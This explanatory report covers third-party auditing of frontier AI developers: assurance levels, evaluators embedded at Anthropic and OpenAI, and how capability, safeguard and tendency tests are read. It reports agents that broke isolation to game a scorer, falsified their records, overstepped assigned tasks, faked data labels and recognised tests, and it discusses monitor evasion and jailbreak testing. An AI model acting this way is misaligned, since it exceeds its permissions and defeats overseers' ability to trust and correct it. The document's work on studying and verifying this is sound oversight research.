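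At any level, a single reliable log entry could disprove the claim. Confirming it is much harder, because the auditor needs to know that the list of models is complete. Black-box tests don't help with this, since a model's answers don't show when employees started using it.

At AAL-1 the auditor looks at one system and relies on a signed statement, some documents and a few interviews. The auditor could report that, according to the paperwork, this model was reviewed before its internal release. The audit would not establish whether the paperwork is accurate or what happened with other models.

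An AAL-2 auditor could choose a sample of models, compare their review records with logs and compute records, and ask engineers when they first got access. These checks would probably expose a team that routinely started early. If the auditor found no exceptions, the conclusion would cover only the sampled models, and the sample could not include a model that the developer had left off its list.

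With AAL-3 access, the auditor would watch training runs and internal releases as they happened and use compute records to look for large runs missing from the list. The auditor could then say that the company had followed the rule for every model above an agreed size since monitoring began. The auditor would still depend on old records for earlier models, and someone could hide a model by tampering with the monitoring.

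At AAL-4, separate teams would test the monitoring equipment, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. Together, these measures could rule out even fairly small secret uses, unless the company had found an unanticipated way to cheat. Even with such uses ruled out, the auditor would have established only the order of two events, not whether the safety review was adequate.

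### What changed after December 2025

According to Brundage and colleagues, the field had barely reached AAL-1 in December 2025. Many evaluators had only public access, while a few private groups had seen chains of thought, some internal documents and models without their usual safeguards. Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in all of that work. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. Developers also changed models during tests, and often would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training.

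Access widened within months. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and disclosed non-public facts such as how they used the models internally. The main finding, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. An evaluator testing only public products could not have reached that conclusion.

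Access was narrower when METR and the research group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices that summer to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

Neither this investigation nor METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring lasted the months that AAL-2 requires, and each covered a small part of a company. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in the autumn could give those evaluators enough time.

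### A proposal, not a tested scale

Nobody has yet shown that the four levels measure what they are meant to measure. Brundage and colleagues call them "preliminary sketches" and want a future oversight body to specify them more rigorously. They also suggest testing whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but they report no results. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues did not use the levels.

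The definitions need work too. The paper classes chains of thought and output probabilities as gray-box evidence, yet it includes both in AAL-1, whose access it describes as black-box. Each level also sets time, access and method as a package, though actual audits can combine them differently. METR's tester at Anthropic had unusually deep access to one system for three weeks, which matches no row of the table. Until someone refines the scale, auditors should state the access, time and assumptions alongside any level they claim.

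*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings that combine access with performance. The lowest means that the assessor had too little access to judge, and the next means that access was adequate but the company fell short of basic industry expectations. An AAL keeps confidence separate from the verdict, so readers cannot convert one scale into the other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no existing scheme, including the AALs, audits whether staff understand the systems they are responsible for. An engineer might answer an auditor's questions honestly and still be wrong about code that AI agents wrote.

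The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, founded an institute called AVERI to promote auditing. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer where two of the paper's co-authors work. AVERI describes itself as a think tank and is not looking for audit clients. These ties are a reason for people outside the group to test the levels.

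### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit what verifiers see. An evaluator working at the developer's office may overhear plans unrelated to the audit or pick up know-how that a rival would value. Remote access is also risky, because someone who steals an evaluator's login might reach the model.

A written finding can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a US federal court that ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While audits remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by never commissioning one, so the law can favour less careful developers.

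On-site review addresses many security concerns. The evaluator works on the company's devices in a secure room, sees only the systems relevant to the audit, and removes only material that the company has screened. Other industries already use similar arrangements. Banks under inspection by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to their systems. In patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and may not remove copies. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential data but take no part in decisions where that data could create a conflict of interest.

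Contracts can require evaluators to keep information confidential and to observe a cooling-off period before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that, with strong enough terms, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who is free to move straight to a rival. Researchers are also developing cryptographic and hardware methods that would let a company prove a fact without revealing the data behind it.

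Verification mostly requires developers to spend staff time on vetting, supervision and answering questions. Much of this resembles taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a single point of contact would reduce the work. The burden may be heavier for evaluators, since few organisations can do the work. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI-assisted analysis of the agents' records alone cost about $400,000.

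Some protections for the developer weaken the audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot watch the tests, so that it cannot train its models to pass them. But if the evaluator uses the company's devices and the company logs all activity, the company may be able to see exactly what the evaluator is testing. A neutral party could hold those logs and open them only after a suspected leak. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company hide a bad result.

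A developer may still refuse to show something. Brundage and colleagues say that if it gives no adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. Under the stricter rule in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the whole system gets the lowest rating if the assessor lacks the access needed to rate one part of it, even if the results for every other part are good.

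## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A visiting auditor has to request each document and can request only those they know about. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices, on its equipment, with standing access to some of its systems, and so can follow a lead without negotiating access each time. How useful this arrangement is depends on who gets in, what they can open, what they may publish and what the company can remove from their reports.

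In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others (essay quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

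### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to see the safety material it keeps confidential and to publish their reasoned conclusions. It asks that they understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and hold no equity in the company. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

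Six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A published report could therefore state a conclusion without the evidence for it.

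Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The daily presence is similar, but a bank examiner works for a government agency, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few people, it is too close to Anthropic socially, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the hardest to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. METR does have more freedom to disclose its findings than a bank examiner, whose findings about a particular bank usually stay confidential.

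### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organisations a separate task instead of admitting one team with broad access.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will test: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Auditors rarely start from claims this clear, although the second depends on how demanding the tests are. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, checkpoints (versions saved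 during training), training data and monitoring records.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the company's monitors. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

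Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Its staff will read past transcripts and safety documents and use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see it as verification, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

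| Term | METR at Anthropic | The organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Amodei promised "ongoing" access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Systems and data | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Models, data and records selected for each task |
| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews in one 11-week assessment | Apollo: pre-approved staff, or others if OpenAI knows about the conversation |
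| Publication | METR publishes without a company veto | Apollo plans two public reports. Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, and for Transluce any non-public information. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can investigate but cannot yet report it as a finding. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

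Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar right. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see the results on internal-only models that the public won't see.

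Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This right lets readers know that an evaluator was denied access and draw their own conclusions, though it does not give the evaluator that access.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

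OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

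The programme may be a reasonable start, as argued in the reply, but the reply does not show that it matches the pledge. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI missed its commitment. He notes that the company presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

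Despite its narrow access, METR may learn more about one large training run than an evaluator free to examine many runs would learn about ten. But it would be unable to notice a problem in a different run. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### A year of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

METR's staff had been reviewing Anthropic's accounts of its own risks for a year before they began working inside the company. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to take actions leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could check both the argument and whether the public version hid anything that would change a reader's mind. METR (2026) again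 worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

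METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research considerably, and so add to the danger, long before it could do the research alone. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning of this. From August, METR was able to look for such evidence itself.

### The acceleration assessment

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The scores covered both released and unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves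 or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

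Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success, and may not apply to messier work.

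The cause was harder to determine. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at 2.0 times its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times that old pace without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025.

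The public cannot check much of this. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement, and its terms let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would interest its rivals.

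METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. A second evaluator with the same access could check that judgement without Anthropic publishing anything more.

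### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had accelerated its research. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

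The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the report used a factor of two as its yardstick. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

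METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. Because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its July models had crossed it. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic gave a different reason.

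This result bears more directly on compliance than any other from embedding so far. An outsider with only the August report would have had no grounds for doubting its claim that Anthropic was below a factor of two. METR could see that the company's own analysts were less certain, and could say so publicly.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR had an early and much narrower form of inside access when it investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, and in July some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why.

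The three investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with 1,196 transcripts, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main communication channel. As a result, the investigators substantially revised and expanded their report.

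They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though some of the transcripts had gaps. Auditors could use this method on any company that supplies its own records, if there is a second set of records to compare them with.

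The report concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignments. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small, obvious examples in about 7% of transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

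Several things remained beyond the investigators' reach:

- **Whether the records were intact.** By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered them much but could not rule it out.
- **Whether the AI analysis was right.** No human could read all the transcripts, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and METR could not exclude the possibility that they had lied.
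- **What happened before and after.** OpenAI's terms left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of the company's own infrastructure.
- **Whether OpenAI responded well.** Its safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

The redactions weakened this report less than the acceleration assessment. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report points out. METR depends on companies inviting it in, and it acknowledged that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

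A fuller inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Would an embedded evaluator have caught it?

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. The paper gives three general reasons why final tests fall short: some of the worst risks come from models that a company is using internally, long before release; many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model; and a model may recognise that it is being tested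 and behave differently.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts support it. The main model in the attack was internal, so there was no release before which to run a final test. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part, and METR had published a pre-release evaluation of it about two weeks before the attack. Testing one model on its own also could not easily have revealed what hundreds of agents would do once they could talk to each other.

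Embedding evaluators would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The best argument that it would have is that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, according to what OpenAI's researchers told METR. An evaluator who was reading training records or talking to those researchers in June could well have learned of this and asked what would happen if the agents found a channel in a test of hacking skills. Broad access like METR's at Anthropic would have made this more likely than OpenAI's November terms, under which the relevant training run would have had to be in scope or the relevant person on the approved list.

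The evaluator would then have had to persuade somebody to act. OpenAI's own staff had better access than any outsider, and the tests still went ahead. Once the tests had started, there was little time to act. The agents' main message board appeared on 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and it was winding down by 12 July. The two companies' published terms cover access and reporting but not a power to halt a test, and no public report could have appeared that quickly.

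So embedding evaluators would probably have improved the odds of an early warning, though a warning would still have been unlikely. It would more surely have helped afterwards, because evaluators already inside could have started at once, chosen their own transcripts and looked for the behaviour's origins in training. But the public might not have learned the results. Under the terms Transluce accepted in November, it could not have published its findings on the main model involved, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

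## Testing models as evidence of compliance

Many promises in safety frameworks take the form "if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y". A verifier can use documents and logs to check whether the company installed the safeguard, but needs tests to find out whether the model can do X and whether the safeguard works.

### From a threshold to a score

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry for models that could give novices meaningful help creating known severe threats. Nobody can test this directly, because doing so would require novices to try to make weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company did instead for Astra, which it released that September.

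OpenAI hypothesized that one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people gain by doing experiments and seldom write down. It chose four sets of questions about that skill and gave each an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts answer. It then tried various prompts and supporting software to draw out Astra's best performance, a step called elicitation, and compared the scores with the thresholds.

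| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions. A refusal does not show whether the model could have answered, and an attacker who got past the refusals might obtain the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores above the threshold when refusals count as successes and well below it when they don't. A verifier could narrow the gap between the two scores by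 testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is not trained to refuse.

Scores also depend partly on chance. If the 60 tacit-knowledge questions are a random sample of those the testers could have written, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 90% runs from about 80% to 95%, so its lower end only just reaches the threshold. The thresholds are also estimates. The virology threshold comes from 36 experts, who answered 22% of the questions correctly on average.

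Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. Once a company accepts that a threshold applies, the exact score matters much less, and the verifier can focus on the safeguards.

A claim that a model is below a threshold is harder to verify. OpenAI's next level, Critical, covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four tests for that level. However, OpenAI said three of those thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. The verifier therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried, including how much computing power they used and whether they retrained the model for the task.

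Developers sometimes set a threshold without saying what test score would cross it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the company's second biological threshold, but complained that readers could not tell what result would have crossed it. In the trial he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An auditor could confirm these figures and still not know whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

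OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no number either, but in this case the evidence suggested that a model, Astra, had reached it. A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of known flaws. Those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" systems, but OpenAI decided that it was enough and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

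### Testing safeguards

Safeguard testers try to get past a model's protections, unlike capability testers, who try to help the model succeed at a task. The result of a safeguard test depends on the attackers' skill and how many attempts they get. In one test, the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while working. OpenAI reports that at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases for Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both percentages would have been lower if the attackers had had only one attempt.

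The choice of attacks can make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from AI attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those models did badly on the set as a result, so the gap between their results and Astra's overstates the improvement. Astra could also have done well only because it had trained on similar attacks. To check for this, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

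OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the released product. The results probably understate how well the whole product resists attack, and they provide no evidence about the filters. If a developer's framework includes a promise of effective filters, the verifier has to test the product with the filters on. The verifier also has to confirm that the tested model and configuration are the ones customers use.

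### Testing tendencies

Tests of a model's tendencies measure how often it misbehaves when it has the opportunity, without being told to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

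OpenAI warns that this zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and another test in the same document supports that warning. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, including trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

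Both tests check whether a model stays within its assigned task, but Astra's failure rate was zero in one and 12% in the other. An auditor who used only the test with no failures could have concluded that Astra met a criterion such as "the model stays within its authorised scope".

Rare misbehaviour also takes many runs to find. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no falsification about 60% of the time.

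### What 300 attempts without a failure can show

Suppose a verifier attacks a safeguard 300 times and it holds every time. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguard fails on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

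If a model completes about 300 test attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

The result is compatible with a perfect safeguard, but also with one that fails once in a hundred attempts, or about 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the verifier would need about three million attempts without a failure.

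Even the 1% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and test sets often break that condition. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten attacks, and the rewordings make no difference to the result, the verifier has made only ten independent attempts and the upper bound is 26%. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the bound for 300 independent attempts doubles to about 2%.

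Real attackers cause a bigger problem because they do not pick attacks at random. They learn from each failure and change their approach, so a safeguard that stopped 300 prepared prompts could still fail against a new one. Once attackers find a jailbreak that works, they can reuse and share it, and nearly all of the next thousand attempts might succeed.

After the test, the developer may also update the model or connect it to new tools, and customers may find uses the testers never considered. But the bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind on the same system. In Apollo's study, for example, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. This puts the upper bound on falsification at 0.015% per run for that task with that explanation, but sets no bound for a different task.

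Verifiers can deal with part of this by hiring skilled attackers who adapt as they go, and by testing again after major changes. They can then report how many hours the attackers needed to get past a safeguard. That figure is often more useful than a failure rate for judging the safeguard, but verifiers can't use it to predict how many failures would occur in a million uses.

### Whether the test measures the danger

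Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text. A reviewer should ask whether success shows an ability to attack real targets or only skill at puzzles.

Two biology tests that OpenAI has retired show how a test can lack validity. In one, the model designed DNA sequences to bind to certain proteins. Other AI models scored the designs by predicting how well they would bind, with no laboratory check, so a model could in principle score well by reproducing the scorers' mistakes. In the other test, the model had to identify which proteins in each group of five would bind to a target, without being told how many did. But one of the test's variables had a name containing "single_true", and some interim versions of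 the model inferred that each group had only one.

The main recent review of this problem is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks selected from the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) included evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little way of telling a real difference between models from chance.

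Most of these were not the tests that developers use for dangerous abilities, so the percentages may not apply to those tests. When two reviewers judged the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately. Still, OpenAI adapted at least one of its biology tests from a public dataset, and verifiers can apply the review's advice to any test. Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the property being tested, measuring its components separately, and checking whether something irrelevant, such as a strict answer format, affects the score. They also warn against reusing human exams uncritically. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score may not predict how well a model handles harder ones.

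### Models that recognise tests

A valid test can still mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The models were asked to classify 746 records of AI interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

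The study measured an ability that the researchers deliberately prompted, so it does not show how often models think about being tested when nobody asks. It also assumes that the models answered honestly. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

Other evaluators have looked at whether models show awareness of being tested without being prompted. Apollo found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

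For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at the model's internal workings. An AI judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A verifier would need that estimate to know how far to discount the audit's results.

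A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In the British institute's hacking tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, its 60 failures are weaker evidence of real danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went beyond their instructions. A verifier should therefore not dismiss a failure just because the model called the situation fake.

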